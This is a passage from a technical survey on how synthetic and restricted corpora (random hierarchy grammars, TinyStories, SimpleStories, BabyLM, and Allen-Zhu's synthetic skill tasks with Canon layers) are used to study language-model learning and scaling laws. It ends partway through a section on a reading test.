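Language models are trained without class labels, so Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, trained networks to predict the last symbol of each string from the others. The useful correlations are between the last symbol and earlier ones, and they weaken in steps with distance. The nearest neighbour shares a parent with the last symbol, the next two share a grandparent, and so on. In the example grammar, the correlation drops by a factor of m = 4 each time the distance doubles, which corresponds to β = log m / log s = 2.

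Sampling noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so a correlation 4 times weaker takes 16 times as much data to detect. To use the symbols up to level ℓ of the tree, a network needs about

P(ℓ) = v × m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − m/v^(s−1))

examples. The exponent is twice as steep as in classification because the rules can vary along both branches that lead down from the common ancestor, whereas a class label fixes the top of the tree and leaves only one branch. Applied to the worked grammar, the theory gives the following steps. The last column is an upper bound on the loss.

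| Preceding symbols the model can use | Examples needed | Possible last symbols, on average | Loss at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 8 | 2.08 |
| 1 | 64 | 4.4 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 2.9 | 1.05 |
| 7 | 16,384 | 2.2 | 0.77 |

Learning to use the full context takes 16,384 examples, an eighth of all strings, compared with 512 for classification. These numbers are again rough, because the theory assumes large v and m. In experiments with v = 32 and m = 8, Cagnetta and Wyart found that the loss of transformers fell in steps near the predicted numbers of examples. With many levels, the steps add up to a power law, so sudden gains and smooth improvement have the same cause in this model.

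They then asked whether limited data also limits the usable context in real text. They trained character-level transformers on Shakespeare's lines and on Wikipedia articles, with contexts of different lengths. Models with short contexts stopped improving earlier. In Shakespeare the correlations fell with β ≈ 1.4, which implies that the data needed to exploit a context of length t should grow as t^2.8. When they rescaled the learning curves accordingly, the curves for different context lengths coincided.

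Unlike the strings generated by the random hierarchy model, real sentences have trees of different shapes, some of their syntax is not context-free, and many are ambiguous. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis that builds on the model, suggests extending the model so that a network would have to use the wider context to infer the most probable tree.

### Predicting a scaling exponent from text

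A scaling law describes how loss falls as training is scaled up. When data is the only bottleneck, the loss above its floor is roughly proportional to P^(−α), where P is the number of training tokens. Developers measure α by training many models. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, instead calculate it from β and γ, without using an artificial grammar.

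Their argument generalises the one for the hierarchy. With P tokens, the noise in a measured correlation is about P^(−1/2). A correlation of strength n^(−β) is visible only if it exceeds the noise, so the model can use tokens up to a distance n* that grows as P^(1/(2β)). If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, its loss is close to H(n*), which lies above the floor by an amount proportional to n*^(−γ). Substituting one expression into the other gives

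α = γ / (2β)

In the worked grammar, β is 2 and γ comes out at 1, so α is 0.25.

The researchers tested the formula on TinyStories, a corpus of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They calculated β by counting pairs of tokens. Counting doesn't work for γ because almost every long context occurs only once. They instead trained models and used the loss at each position in the context as an upper limit on H(n). Several kinds of transformer, a non-transformer network called Mamba and a method based on counting phrases converged on the same curve.

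| | TinyStories | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| γ (fall of conditional entropy) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β (fall of correlation) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted α | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

With these exponents, ten times as much data removes about 35% of the excess loss on TinyStories and 28% on WikiText. To test the predictions on trained models, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues took the best loss at each data size and fitted an exponent to the first few points, then to more of them. The fitted exponent's 95% confidence interval overlapped the predicted range when the fit used up to 10 of the first 12 points on TinyStories and when it used all 8 on WikiText.

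A second test, harder to pass by chance, compares the learning curves for each position in the context, which look very different. If the theory is right, dividing the amount of data by n^(2β) and multiplying the loss by n^γ should make them all fall on the same curve. They did for GPT-2-style models on both corpora. For a LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, the curves lined up better with a β between 0.6 and 0.7 than with the measured 0.88, and the researchers do not explain why.

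This is the best quantitative link so far between text statistics and a scaling law, but it has weaknesses. Although γ describes how loss depends on context and α how it depends on data, γ comes from the losses of trained networks, so it is not fully independent of what it helps to predict. Correlations in WikiText fall in two stages, and the analysis uses only the first, up to a distance of about 32 tokens. With the largest training sets, the models could exploit a few tens of tokens of context, whereas current frontier models have contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. The rescaling also uses the total loss without subtracting its floor, which is harmless only while the floor is small compared with the loss.

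The uniform random hierarchy model is also far from matching the measured statistics of text. With s = 2, it would need m ≈ 1.8 and v ≈ 2.3 to match both TinyStories exponents, but the formulas assume that v and m are large, and real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens. The model explains how correlations can govern learning, but matching the exponents as well would require a less regular grammar.

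### Separate skills instead of a tree

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose a rival account without hierarchy in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assume that prediction depends on many separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. They also assume that a model either has a quantum or lacks it, that it learns the most useful quanta first, and that the frequency with which the k-th quantum is needed falls as k^(−(α+1)). A model that has learned the first n quanta then has an excess loss proportional to the combined frequency of the quanta it lacks, which scales as n^(−α).

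A scaling law requires one more assumption about what limits n. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the exponent for parameters is α. If each must appear in the training data a fixed number of times, the exponent for data is α/(α+1).

Michaud and colleagues built a task that satisfies these assumptions. The input has 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on, and 100 task bits. The active control bit selects three task bits, and the network must output whether the number of ones among them is odd. The frequencies of the 500 subtasks follow a power law with α = 0.4. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, but the average loss fell smoothly, in line with exponents of 0.4 for parameters and 0.29 for data.

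Evidence from real language models is weaker. In Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, loss fell with an exponent of 0.083 across the six smaller models tested, while the largest departed from the trend. If quanta explain this, the loss on a single token should often drop suddenly at one model size. Michaud and colleagues found such tokens, but on most tokens the loss fell at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions draw on many quanta, but this explanation makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since a smooth curve no longer counts against it. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from a model of how data points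 cluster, instead of assuming one, and suggests that networks learn the quanta gradually and in parallel.

The two accounts predict different results when only the frequencies change. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, tested this by giving the rules at one level of the random hierarchy model Zipf-like probabilities, proportional to k^(−(1+a)). In classification, after a long initial phase whose length depended on the hierarchy, the error fell as P^(−a/(1+a)), the same form as in the quantization model. In next-token prediction, the exponent did not change. Rare rules took longer to learn and the final loss was different, but learning each further level of the tree still required m² times as much data. The learning curves of transformers trained on grammars ranging from equal rule frequencies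 to a single rule per symbol all approached the same slope.

Language models train by next-token prediction, and for that task this result favours the hierarchy. However, it comes from an artificial grammar with a fixed tree and unequal frequencies at only one level. The same experiment would be hard to run on English, because changing the word frequencies would also change the sentences.

### Scaling laws without power laws in the data

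Both accounts trace the power law in the loss to a power law in the text. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, show that the loss can follow a power law without one in the training data. They connected 8,192 points at random with about 50,000 links and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next step of a random walk along the links. All points were about equally common, and correlations fell exponentially. The loss still followed power laws, with exponents of 0.75 for data and 1.03 for parameters. For data scaling, the mean squared error of the power-law fits was at least 50 times smaller than that of exponential fits.

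The horizon theory doesn't apply here, because only the last step matters and the network only has to estimate a table of probabilities more precisely. Simple counting alone would give an exponent of 1 for data. So a designer can't tell from a straight line on a log-log plot which mechanism produced it.

Barkeshli and colleagues also made artificial text by progressively simplifying natural language. They trained transformers with four, two and one layers on web text, used them to generate new corpora, and added a corpus in which each token depends only on the previous one. As the text became simpler, the exponent for parameters moved steadily in one direction, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. This counts somewhat against the idea that long-range correlations set the data exponent, though the two sets of experiments are hard to compare. Barkeshli and colleagues fit a floor to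 every curve and warn that omitting it can make an exponent look less than half its real size. If this affects the measurements on TinyStories and WikiText, γ and α could both be too low and still agree with each other over the range tested.

### Checking the fit

Researchers usually check artificial text by measuring the same statistics on it and on real text and seeing whether they agree. *Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026) gives one of the more thorough examples. Its generator draws a new small random program for every sequence. The program has between 8 and 32 hidden values and updates each one from a few others by a random formula. At every step, it rounds eight of the values to 0 or 1 to form a byte. Some values change only every second, fourth or eighth step, or less often, and so link bytes that are far apart.

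They compared 500 such sequences with 500 from each of six Wikipedias (English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean) on six statistics. Four were single numbers, including compressibility and the Zipf exponent for pairs of bytes. The other two were curves showing conditional entropy as context grows and the dependence between bytes at distances up to 512. The generator's range overlapped that of the real languages on all six statistics, while each of four simpler generators failed on at least one of the single numbers. Independent draws from a Zipf distribution, for instance, had plausible byte frequencies but compressed too poorly.

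When Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich made all hidden values change at every step, the total long-range dependence fell by 18%, but the four single-number measures stayed the same. A designer who checked only those four measures would have missed the difference. The measures also vary widely between artificial sequences, because each sequence comes from a different program. Real text falls within their range, but a typical artificial sequence may still not resemble it.

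Combining several checks into one score can also hide a poor result. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) adds up points for the decline of grammatical links with distance, for Zipf-like frequencies and for the absence of defects such as one token dominating the corpus, so a good result on frequencies can make up for a poor one on structure. Reporting each statistic separately is safer.

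### What matching statistics can miss

A network can learn very different things from two texts that match perfectly on the chosen statistics. The Rudin–Shapiro sequence is a string of two symbols, with each term determined by a simple rule from the binary digits of its position. Its correlations are zero at every distance, like those of coin flips, so a designer who fitted only symbol frequencies and pairwise correlations would accept coin flips as a copy of it. Yet the model that Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich trained on their artificial sequences needed only 0.04 bits per symbol to predict the sequence after seeing a million terms, while a coin flip always requires 1 bit. The regularity was in combinations of more than two symbols, which pairwise statistics do not measure.

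The same text can also fit more than one rule. Cagnetta and Wyart cite experiments in which the training data fitted both a hierarchical grammar and a simpler rule without hierarchy. Neither recurrent networks nor transformers consistently learned the hierarchical rule. Since both rules fit equally well, the text's statistics cannot show which one a network has learned. Researchers have to test the network on new strings where the two rules give different results.

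What a network learns also depends on its architecture. The formula γ/(2β) assumes that the network quickly makes full use of every correlation it can detect, and Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues expect shallow networks to violate this assumption. Convolutional networks learn some artificial hierarchies faster than the theory allows, because they apply the same operation at every position and so can reuse what they learn at one position at all the others. An artificial corpus that matches English for one architecture may therefore match it poorly for another.

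The direct test is to train the same architecture on artificial and real text and compare the learning curves, or to measure how well a model trained on one predicts the other. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich used the second method. They chose the generator settings for training by how well the resulting model predicted natural text, and these differed from the settings that best matched the statistics of the six languages.

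## Simplified stories and child-sized corpora

Researchers can train models on a limited part of a real language instead of inventing one. TinyStories restricts the vocabulary and subject matter to those of stories for small children. The BabyLM Challenge restricts the amount of text to roughly what a child hears. In both cases, researchers don't know the exact rules behind the text, as they would with an artificial grammar, but they no longer have to show that the text resembles language.

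### Stories for three-year-olds

In early 2023, small language models trained on ordinary text wrote badly. GPT-2 small, with 125 million parameters, rarely stayed consistent for more than a few words. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) asked whether this was because English was too hard for a network of that size or because the training text covered too many subjects. A model trained on Wikipedia has to learn both grammar and a vast number of facts. Eldan and Li wanted a corpus with normal grammar and simple reasoning but few facts.

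Eldan and Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write the corpus. When simply asked for stories, the models wrote ones that were too similar. Eldan recalls in Quanta Magazine's *Tiny Language Models Come of Age* that about a fifth of GPT-4's stories for four-year-olds had children at the park who were scared of the slides. He and Li therefore drew a verb, a noun and an adjective at random from a list of about 1,500 simple words and required each story to use all three. They also drew features for the stories to include, such as dialogue, a plot twist or a bad ending. Given "decorate", "thunder", "ancient" and a bad ending, GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl who decorates her room in an ancient house until thunder brings down the roof. The corpus has about two million stories.

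To grade a trained model, Eldan and Li gave it about 50 story openings, many of which stopped mid-sentence, and had it write ten endings for each. GPT-4 then marked the endings out of 10. The first three rows show eight-layer models trained on TinyStories.

| Model | Grammar | Consistency with opening | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million parameters | 6.14 | 4.45 | 4.68 |
| 2.5 million parameters | 7.23 | 7.10 | 5.97 |
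| 8.3 million parameters | 7.72 | 8.02 | 6.54 |
| GPT-2 large, 774 million parameters | 6.43 | 6.04 | 4.30 |
| GPT-4 | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.21 |

The smallest model wrote passable sentences but didn't follow the story. The larger ones mostly did, though their reasoning was still weak. In one test, Lily asks her mother for a dog, her mother says no, and the model has to say what Lily asks for instead. The 2.5-million-parameter model had her ask her mother for a dog again, while a 33-million-parameter model had her ask her father for a cat. During training, grammar levelled off before consistency and creativity did. Wider networks, which represent each token with more numbers, did better on facts, and deeper ones did better at keeping track of the story.

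The comparison with GPT-2 favours the TinyStories models, because GPT-2 was trained on very different text and never specialised in children's stories. Comparisons among the TinyStories models avoid this problem. They also needed little compute, since each model took at most 30 hours to train on one graphics processor.

### Fixing the templates

*Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara et al., 2025) reports that 59% of the stories in TinyStories contain the phrase "once upon a time". TinyStories also has duplicates, stray characters and some graphic violence. It has no labels, so researchers who want only stories about a particular theme, such as betrayal, have to search for them.

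Their replacement, SimpleStories, has about two million stories each in English and Japanese, written by GPT-4o-mini. Every prompt sets a theme, a topic, a style and a narrative device, and these settings become the story's labels. Half the prompts also specify a grammatical feature, such as relative clauses, and a third of them specify a type of author, such as a pedant. To stop the stories from opening alike, each prompt also sets the part of speech and initial letter of the first word. The most common four-word phrase, "took a deep breath", appears in 7.5% of the English stories.

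When GPT-4o-mini was asked to identify the labels from the text, it picked the right topic out of 48 for 49% of the stories, but the right style out of 23 for only 14.5%. Researchers can therefore select stories by topic with more confidence than by style.

Finke and colleagues trained models with 1.25 million to 35 million parameters, and these generally scored higher than the 33-million-parameter TinyStories model. But much of the gain came from a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The new tokenizer has 4,096 possible tokens instead of GPT-2's 50,257, and it raised the coherence score of their largest model by about 27 points out of 100. They did not build a matching tokenizer for TinyStories, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the better stories contributed. The 33 million in the TinyStories model's name also understates its size, which is 68 million by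 their count, because it leaves out the parameters that represent the vocabulary.

Eldan, Li and others at Microsoft also applied the method at a larger scale, training models with about a billion parameters on synthetic programming examples and textbooks. In their own tests, these models compared well with larger ones.

### A childhood's worth of words

*Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) invited researchers to train the best language model they could on 100 million words (the Strict track) or 10 million (Strict-Small). The larger limit is based on studies of how much language children are exposed to. *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a child is exposed to 3 to 7 million words a year, or at most about 100 million by the age of 12. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 150,000 times that number.

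The organisers provide a corpus, though participants may use their own. The 2025 version has about 29 million words of recorded conversations with children, 26 million of children's books, 20 million of film subtitles, 15 million of Simple English Wikipedia and 9 million of adult conversation.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair contains an acceptable sentence and a slightly different unacceptable one, such as "the keys to the cabinet are here" and "the keys to the cabinet is here". A model scores a point when it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so random guessing scores about 50%. Individual people score about 90%, and their pooled answers score 96%.

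Wilcox and colleagues, who include the organisers of BabyLM, give three reasons for training on human-sized corpora. One is that the resulting models can provide evidence in a long dispute about how children learn grammar. To turn "the man who is tall is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front. Most sentences a child hears would also fit the wrong rule of moving the first "is", yet children learn the right one. Many linguists conclude that some knowledge of grammar is innate. If a network with no built-in grammar learned the rule from the same evidence, it would show that innate knowledge isn't necessary, though it wouldn't show that children learn without it. A model trained on trillions of words can't show this, because it may have seen thousands of the rare sentences that distinguish the two rules, or linguistics textbooks that discuss them.

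The second reason is that many recent large models predict people's reading times less accurately than smaller models do. People tend to spend longer on words that are improbable in context, and psychologists use language models to estimate those probabilities. Better language models gave better predictions of reading time, but only up to a point. A possible explanation is that the large models predict rare words more accurately than people do.

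The third reason is that researchers can search and edit a corpus of 100 million words, and a group with little money can afford to try an idea that will probably fail.

### What the BabyLM rounds found

In the first round, the best BLiMP score in the Strict track was 86%, compared with 84% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The winning system, ELC-BERT, scored 85% with 100 million words and 80% with 10 million, but it had gone through the larger corpus more than 450 times and the smaller one more than 2,000 times. When Wilcox and colleagues retrained it with only 20 passes, its scores dropped slightly, to about the level of other top systems. LTG-BERT, the architecture it builds on, did about as well, so they credit the win to LTG-BERT's four changes to the standard transformer rather than to the extra connections between layers that ELC-BERT added. Since 2025 the rules have limited entries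 to about ten passes.

*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) describes a round that added a corpus of images and text, but no entry beat the organisers' own models on it. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that curriculum learning, which usually means presenting easy text before hard text, was again the most popular idea, but changes to the architecture or training objective worked better. No entry in the Strict track beat the average score of GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner.

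The third round also scored models on how closely they resembled people, for instance in reading times and the order they learned words. In Strict-Small, the model that won on language tasks scored 58.3 there and 8.4 on human-likeness, while the winner on human-likeness scored 53.2 and 31.5. But in the other tracks, models that did better on language tasks also tended to be more human-like.

The type of network that wins is a concern for research on frontier models, because most winners learn at least partly by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides, whereas large generative models usually predict the next token. In *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), which had 18 teams, networks that read in both directions won all three tracks, though a next-token model came third overall. A training method that wins when text is scarce may also help little when text is plentiful, and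 the challenge does not test this.

The fourth round of BabyLM adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). It also comes with a cleaned corpus, because an analysis found that the old one contained more hateful and toxic text than the training data of larger models such as BERT. The workshop is scheduled for late October 2026.

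### Do these models learn like children?

In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) argue that BabyLM has not refuted the case for innate grammar. Wilcox and colleagues found that models did about as well on the BLiMP tasks relevant to that debate as on the others. But BLiMP mostly covers constructions common in any text, while the debate is about rare ones. On a newer test of those rare constructions, GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65%, and even with 50 million words it barely beat guessing on questions like the one about the tall man. The more specific test is better evidence, and it supports Bazin and colleagues' argument.

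They also found no consistent benefit from speech addressed to children. GPT-2 models got the same BLiMP score whether they were trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children or of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues infer that the models learn differently from children. This weakens BabyLM as a model of the child much more than as a model of larger language models. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024), in *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, provide some direct evidence for the second use. They found that larger open models often also had trouble with the grammatical tests that small models trained on BabyLM text learned erratically.

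### What survives the shrinking

TinyStories restricts the content of its text much more than the amount. Its two million stories average 175 words each, for a total of about 350 million words. That is three and a half times the BabyLM limit, though BabyLM text is far more varied.

| | TinyStories | BabyLM, Strict track |
|---|---|---|
| Main restriction | Vocabulary and subject | Number of words |
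| Words | About 350 million | At most 100 million |
| Author | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | People, in the supplied corpus |
| What it keeps | Basic grammar, short plots, everyday cause and effect | Wider grammar, conversation, some narrative and facts |
| What it mostly lacks | Broad knowledge, code, long documents, rare facts | Code, specialist knowledge, repeated evidence for rare facts |

Models trained on these small corpora are best at grammar. On EWoK, a BabyLM test of basic knowledge about the world, the 2025 models scored below 60%, while guessing gives 50%. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats EWoK as a supplementary test because its results appear noisier than BLiMP's, so small differences on it mean little. The BabyLM corpus includes whole books, but the organisers' own models train on at most 512 tokens at a time. The TinyStories models have the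 same limit, so neither system is suited to studying how a model uses a fact from many pages earlier.

Models may lack some abilities because their training is too short. Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM models could not reliably learn a task from examples in the prompt. They cite evidence that the attention components required for this learning form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, while the BabyLM rules allow about 1 billion words, including repeats.

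### When a language model writes the training text

A corpus written by a language model reflects the model's writing habits as well as the language. In TinyStories, 17% of the stories contain "a little girl named". SimpleStories has far fewer fixed openings, but it still repeats phrases that GPT-4o-mini uses often, including "felt a spark of", "a girl named Mia" and "a boy named Leo". The frequencies of four-word phrases roughly follow Zipf's law in both corpora, so checking for that pattern would not reveal the repetition.

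The sampling method also removes rare events. At each step, the program that generated SimpleStories chose only from the most likely next tokens, enough to cover 90% of the probability. Suppose the excluded tokens together had an average chance of 2% at each step. Without the cut-off, 99% of 225-token stories would contain at least one of them, but with it none do. The small model is therefore never trained on some of the unlikely tokens that make human text hard to predict.

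These habits end up in the trained network. Finke and colleagues looked for the strongest links from one token to the next in two one-layer models. In the TinyStories model, the strongest link led from the start of a story to "once", and 6–10% of the strongest links involved stray characters. The SimpleStories model mostly linked pieces of the same word. A researcher looking for the mechanisms of English in the TinyStories model could easily find mechanisms for reproducing a GPT-3.5 template instead.

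Model-written text also makes Eldan and Li's main result harder to interpret. Their small models may have written well because the subject was narrow, or partly because GPT's phrasing is unusually predictable. Eldan and Li checked the output for overlap with the training stories and concluded that the models were not just copying them, but a model can write new stories and still rely on stock phrases. Training the same models on human-written stories with the same vocabulary would help separate the two explanations. GPT-4 also helped write the corpus and then graded the models trained on it, which could bias the grades. Chandra Bhagavatula of the Allen Institute for AI told Quanta Magazine that he would have liked to see human grades as well, though he doubted that any bias would affect comparisons between models trained on similar stories.

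In BabyLM, model-written text can defeat the purpose of the word limit. The 2024 winner drew a third of its training data from Cosmopedia, a collection of such text. Each word counted once towards the limit, but the model that wrote it had learned from far more text than any child hears. The winner's score shows how well a small model can learn from a carefully written corpus, but is weaker evidence of what it could learn from a child's experience.

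## Synthetic skill tasks for comparing architectures

To compare two architectures, researchers usually train a model of each kind on natural text and see which scores higher on standard tests. On a typical university budget, chance can determine which one scores higher. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1, trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. Changing the random seed could shift the score by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and by 1 to 3 points on most similar tests. On questions that required combining two facts from the prompt, every architecture did about as well as guessing, so those questions couldn't show which was better.

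His alternative is a "synthetic pretraining playground" of five generated tasks, one for each skill. A model trains from scratch on a single task, with unlimited fresh examples, and has to answer without writing out intermediate steps. On four of the tasks, the models have 8 or 12 layers and fewer than 100 million parameters.

Allen-Zhu sets the difficulty so that models of this size get some answers right and some wrong. Each task has three levels, and he uses an easier version of one task for the weaker architectures. Training mixes easy and hard examples so that models can learn a skill in stages, but most of the tests use only the hardest ones. All architectures train on the same data for the same number of steps. A low score therefore means that a model learns the skill slowly, and it might still succeed with more training.

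### The five tasks

**Depo** tests reasoning depth, or how many steps a model can follow internally. Each item lists the links of a closed loop in shuffled order. Given C→A, B→D, A→B and D→C, the model might have to name the point three steps after A, which is C. The largest loops have 375 points. In a second variant, the loops are shorter but each point's name is five to seven tokens long, so the model must also identify where each name begins and ends.

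**Brevo** tests breadth, the ability to keep track of many dependencies at once. Suppose C depends on A and B, E depends on C, and F depends on D. If asked about E, the model must list everything E depends on, directly or indirectly, with each item placed after the items it depends on. Both "A, B, C" and "B, A, C" are correct. One missing or misplaced item makes the whole answer wrong, and the largest problems have 110 items.

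**Capo** measures how many facts a model can store in its weights. The training text consists of invented biographies, such as that of Anya Briar Forger, who was born on October 2, 1996, and studied communications at MIT. Each biography appears 100 times in varied wording, and the score is the number of bits the model stores per parameter. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, so a memorised date counts for about 16 bits. The models range from 1 million to 500 million parameters.

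**Mano** requires a model to combine facts it has memorised. In the item "+ × 7 5 − 4 9", each operator comes before the numbers it applies to, so the expression means (7 × 5) + (4 − 9), which is 30. The answer is 7, the remainder when 30 is divided by 23. Mano extends modular addition, the standard toy task, because the model has to learn tables for addition, subtraction and multiplication, with 529 entries each, and chain up to 16 operations.

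**Lano** tests grammatical structure. Its strings come from a context-free grammar whose only visible symbols are the digits 1, 2 and 3. They run to hundreds of digits, and part of one might read 221213133. After training, the model has to generate complete valid strings. Unlike in the random hierarchy model, several hidden symbols can produce the same group of digits, and even a reader who knows the rules may need the entire string to tell which symbol produced a group.

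### Four architectures and an unfair comparison

Allen-Zhu compared Transformers with three kinds of linear model. A Transformer uses attention, which lets each token draw on every earlier token, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. A linear model compresses the earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory, so the work per token stays constant.

Gated linear attention (GLA), the simplest of the three, fades the old memory slightly at each token and adds the new information. Gated DeltaNet (GDN) reads what the memory already holds and then writes only a correction, a method called the delta rule. Mamba2 has a more elaborate update based on state-space models, which come from control engineering.

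In the first comparison, GLA did worst overall, Mamba2 was strong on knowledge, and Transformers did best on Depo and Lano. But Mamba2 and GDN included a short convolution, a small component that mixes information from neighbouring tokens, while GLA and the Transformer had none. When Allen-Zhu removed the convolution from Mamba2, its performance fell to about GLA's level.

### The Canon layer

He turned this component into a separate layer that fits into any of the architectures. The hidden state hₜ is the list of numbers that represents token t at some point inside the network. A Canon layer computes a weighted sum of this state and the three before it:

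h′ₜ = w₀ ⊙ hₜ + w₁ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + w₂ ⊙ hₜ₋₂ + w₃ ⊙ hₜ₋₃

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, and the model learns the weights w₀ to w₃. In the version Allen-Zhu recommends, the layer adds this sum to the original hₜ, so it always passes on the token's own information. The layer is named after the musical canon, in which voices repeat a melody after a delay.

Designs before Canon, such as H3, Mamba and Primer, also used short convolutions, but mostly inside the attention or memory component. Allen-Zhu uses up to four in each block of the network, placed before and inside the attention or memory component and before and inside the feed-forward part that follows.

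Canon layers help with recall tasks. Suppose a text contains "A B" and later another "A", and the model has to predict "B". A token only receives information from earlier ones, so the first "A" can't record what follows it. A Transformer therefore usually needs two attention layers, one to copy "A" into the position of "B" and another to find that position later. A Canon layer does the copying directly. In a test of copying 500 tokens, a one-layer Transformer needed hidden states of 128 numbers without Canon layers, but 16 were enough with them.

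This saves at most one attention layer, but the gains in the playground were much larger. On Depo, a Transformer without Canon scored close to zero on four-step questions, while one with Canon got more than half of the eight-step questions right. Adding Canon to GLA took it from one-step to four-step questions. Canon also let Transformers handle problems about 30% larger on Brevo and Mano, and raised knowledge capacity by 10–15%.

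Two observations suggest that most of the benefit comes from how the model learns. Putting Canon only in the first block recovered a small part of the gain. On some versions of Depo, Canon barely changed how quickly models learned one-step questions but greatly sped up learning of questions with more steps.

Allen-Zhu proposes that models learn these tasks in stages. To progress from three steps to four, the lower layers have to start keeping information that three-step questions didn't require. Some of this information belongs to earlier tokens, so corrections during training have to pass back to those tokens as well as down through the layers. Attention can carry these corrections, but it first has to learn which tokens to attend to. Canon adds a short, direct path in every layer. Even Canon layers with fixed random weights gave large gains, which fits this account. The experiments count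 against the simpler explanation, but they do not measure the corrections themselves.

With Canon in every architecture, the playground results were more balanced. The linear models stored about 40% more knowledge per parameter, and the Transformers reasoned two to four times as deeply. Lack of memory can't explain the linear models' shallower reasoning, because the variant of Depo with longer names needs fewer than 1,700 bits at its smallest size, and Mamba2's memory holds about 1.2 million numbers. Allen-Zhu thinks the cause is small errors in storing and retrieving information, which add up over several steps.

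### Sixty-four larger runs

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2, tested whether these findings hold in larger models trained on web text. The manuscript is dated December 2025, when its code and results were already public, but he finished writing it later and cites work from August 2026.

He trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters, on 1 or 2 trillion tokens. The text came from Nemotron-CC, a web corpus that Nvidia filtered and partly rewrote with a language model. One run at 8 billion parameters took about 40,000 processor-hours and cost roughly $100,000. At the same hourly rate, all 64 runs would cost about $3 million.

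Allen-Zhu took care to compare Canon with strong baselines. He tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, for every model, and his plain 8-billion-parameter Transformer scored 2.5 points higher than Nvidia's model of the same size, trained on the same amount of the same data. He also gave the three linear architectures equal memory and divided their parameters in the same way. He used improved versions of GLA and GDN, called GLA5 and GDN2, in which he shrank the output gate, which can take up a third of the memory component's parameters, and used the freed parameters elsewhere in that component.

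The table shows average scores on 13 tests of knowledge and common sense after training on 1 trillion tokens, without and with Canon. The linear models kept their built-in convolution in both cases.

| | 1.3 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 57.7 → 58.9 | 62.3 → 63.8 | 66.9 → 67.7 |
| GLA5 | 56.9 → 59.7 | 63.0 → 64.2 | 67.6 → 68.0 |
| GDN2 | 58.0 → 59.4 | 63.7 → 64.2 | 68.0 → 68.2 |
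| Mamba2 | 58.1 → 58.1 | 62.4 → 63.6 | 67.3 → 67.2 |

The evidence is strongest for Transformers. In all four settings, including one with 2 trillion tokens, the worst run with Canon beat the best run without it. The Transformers with Canon also used a reduced form of rotary position encoding, which gives attention information about how far apart tokens are, so the gain can't be attributed to Canon alone.

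Among the linear models without Canon, GDN2 led GLA5 at every size. With Canon, the two were within 0.3 points, and their training losses were almost the same. Allen-Zhu infers that the delta rule mostly does the neighbour mixing that Canon does more simply. But GDN2 with Canon still led on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, by 1.3 points at 3 billion parameters and 1 point at 8 billion.

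He also measured how much training Canon saves. At 8 billion parameters, the Transformer with Canon reached the plain model's final MMLU score after about 28% fewer tokens. The estimate stayed between 25% and 34% when he smoothed the curves or moved the target score by a point. In the three settings with 1 trillion tokens, the saving showed no clear trend with size for Transformers, but for GLA5 it fell from 62% at 1.3 billion parameters to 40% at 3 billion and 24% at 8 billion. The benefit to linear models may therefore be much smaller at frontier scale.

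Canon makes each training step slower, so it reduces training time by less than it reduces the number of tokens needed. Allen-Zhu estimates a time saving of about 20% with the original code, which added about 13% to the time per step. His newer code adds only 2–3%.

### What the standard tests missed

On the 13 standard tests, GLA5 and GDN2 with Canon scored higher than the Transformer with Canon at every size, but they did much worse on a simple reading test. Allen-Zhu scattered five sentences giving five people's birth years through unrelated Wikipedia text and asked for one person's year.

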